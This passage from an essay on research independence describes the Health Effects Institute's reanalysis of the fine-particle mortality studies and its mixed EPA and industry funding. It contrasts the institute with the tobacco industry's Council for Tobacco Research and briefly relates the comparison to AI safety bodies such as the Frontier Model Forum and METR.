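The design faced its hardest test after 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The EPA based them mainly on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults and compared death rates between cities, adjusting for smoking, weight, exposure at work and other risks. The adjusted death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%) (*Particulate Matter Air Pollution*). The American Cancer Society study linked pollution measurements to deaths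 among about 552,000 adults and also found higher death rates where the air was dirtier.

Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. Critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised to keep the participants' medical information confidential. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent check. This let outsiders test the findings without making anyone's records public.

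The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first audited the data and tried to reproduce the original results. It then tested whether the results depended on the statistical methods or on something the first researchers had missed. Poverty might have explained the link between particles and deaths, since poor people often live in polluted places and die younger for other reasons. The team tested measures such as education, income, poverty and unemployment in the American Cancer Society data, and *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that none of these local conditions accounted for the link.

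The reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. Researchers continued to follow both groups, and *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality* gives the estimates up to 1998 for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air:

| Study | Increase in deaths from all causes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 16% | 7% to 26% |
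| American Cancer Society | 6% | 2% to 11% |

In a town that would otherwise have 100 deaths a year, that much extra pollution would mean about 16 more deaths by the first estimate and 6 more by the second. The intervals overlap, so the studies do not contradict each other, but the size of the effect was much less certain than its existence.

The industry groups that had questioned the studies lost one of their best arguments against the new, tighter limits, which can make engines and fuels more expensive. But the reanalysis threatened vehicle makers less directly than the cancer studies threatened cigarette makers, because power stations and factories also produce fine particles. The EPA faced a risk too. If the team had found a serious error, the agency would have had to defend a new rule without its main evidence.

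The institute has kept publishing results that its funders might not welcome. In 2010 it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution worsens asthma in children. A study it published in 2025 found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped reduce harm to newborns, though short-term local measures against congestion had apparently done little. The American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil also support the institute, and another of its 2025 studies found that oil and gas production was the main source of air pollution around the sites it examined in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado.

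### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute $15 million for the five years to August 2030. The institute expected the award to help pay for 20 to 40 studies. Nineteen makers of vehicles and engines, including Ford, Toyota and Volvo's truck business, also sponsored its research in 2025, so no single company could do much damage by leaving.

The EPA's own funding was insecure. The president had proposed halving the agency's 2026 budget, but Congress cut it by only 4%, according to Healthy Schools Network's *EPA's School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*. The president signed that budget into law on 23 January, funding the agency until the end of September (Goodwin (2026)). HigherGov lists the whole $15 million as committed, which gives the institute some protection from these yearly budget disputes.

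A decision the agency made that same month may matter more in the long run. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA would stop putting a dollar value on better health when it sets limits on air pollution. The agency could still use the institute's research to judge whether a pollutant is harmful. But estimates of the deaths a rule would prevent have less influence if officials assign no monetary value to preventing them when they weigh the rule's costs.

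The institute's protection depends on its two funders wanting different things. An agency that wanted strong rules would have no use for a report slanted towards the car makers, nor would the car makers for one slanted against them, so the institute can keep both funders only by being accurate. If the government and the industry both came to prefer weaker rules, neither would have much reason to defend research that supported stronger ones. The institute did not seem to be changing course in 2026. It called for studies of ways to reduce traffic emissions and planned to open applications in November for its summer 2027 student researchers (*HEI's Summer Fellowship Program*).

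The World Bank, UNICEF and several foundations also fund the institute's work on air pollution around the world, which goes well beyond the American vehicle exhaust it was founded to study. Neither founder is known to have opposed this, so it does not count as an escape. Meta's Oversight Board has sought much the same freedom without success.

### What differed between the two

The institute's main terms have now lasted longer than the council's did. A founder's terms can therefore protect a body's independence for decades if they require it, and a body with such terms has little need to free itself from them.

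| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle makers, with other funders for some programmes |
| Who chose the studies | An advisory board for ordinary grants, lawyers and companies for special projects | A committee of academics, within a plan on which the sponsors are consulted |
| Who controlled publication | Industry lawyers vetted some papers | The institute, which publishes a report on every study |
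| Who needed an answer | No regulator; the companies gained from keeping the question open | A regulator that had to set limits |

The public co-funder is the most visible difference, but public involvement alone does not keep research independent of industry. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join its Tobacco Working Group, which planned research on a less hazardous cigarette. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that officials assumed the companies wanted safer products and had expertise the government lacked. Those companies helped plan the research, whereas neither of the Health Effects Institute's sponsors helps choose its studies.

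Tobacco companies also ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, typically in partnership with governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that internal documents showed the real purpose was to fight regulation, and that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among the young. A government partner that wants to be cooperative can give a company credibility without protecting the public.

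Control over publication seems to be a stronger safeguard, because it works even when a sponsor has influenced the agenda. If the institute's sponsors steered it towards a harmless-looking question and the answer hurt them, the public would still see that answer. But it doesn't help with questions that nobody studies, so the tobacco council could have published all its grantees' papers on cell biology without telling smokers much about cigarettes.

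The EPA helped fund the car-exhaust research and needed the results because it has a legal duty to set limits on air pollution. Research that avoided the question of whether exhaust was harmful would have wasted its money. Car makers also had a reason to want good science, since they knew that limits would come with or without it. No federal agency had general authority over cigarettes until 2009, so tobacco companies could carry on as before for as long as the question of whether smoking was harmful stayed open.

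### Research bodies and oversight bodies

One could reasonably object to using either body as a guide to the others, because both paid for research and did not oversee anyone's conduct. The institute has never had to tell Ford to change an engine, because the EPA does that. Scientists also have shared methods for checking a death rate, so Krewski's team could show that the original researchers had been right, but no reanalysis could settle whether Meta should have left a video online. A company may tolerate an independent body that measures harm and still refuse one that gives orders.

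The comparison fits the AI bodies' research better than their other work. That research includes the safety tests funded by the Frontier Model Forum's grants and METR's evaluations inside Anthropic. METR's right to publish its findings is similar to the institute's rule. The forum's member companies control the body that awards its grants, as the cigarette companies controlled theirs, although the forum has paid for tests that could embarrass its members.

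The second objection is that two cases chosen because they ended so differently cannot show which difference mattered. The bodies differed in all four respects, and they also began 26 years apart. More importantly, car makers could accept the findings about exhaust and stay in business by fitting cleaner engines and raising their prices. The Surgeon General wrote in 1959 that nobody had shown that treating or filtering tobacco materially reduced the danger of lung cancer, and that the best way to lower a person's risk was to stop smoking. A cigarette company that accepted this would have been telling its customers to stop buying its product. Perhaps no set of rules would have made such an industry fund an honest institute for long, or perhaps the companies would have refused to pay for one at all.

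The consultancy BSR's study of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism separates two of the four differences. No regulator needed the study, but BSR kept editorial control and publicly criticised the founding companies' hold on the board. This suggests that control over publication has some value even when no regulator needs the results. But BSR's criticism did those companies very little harm compared with what a link to lung cancer could do to a cigarette maker.
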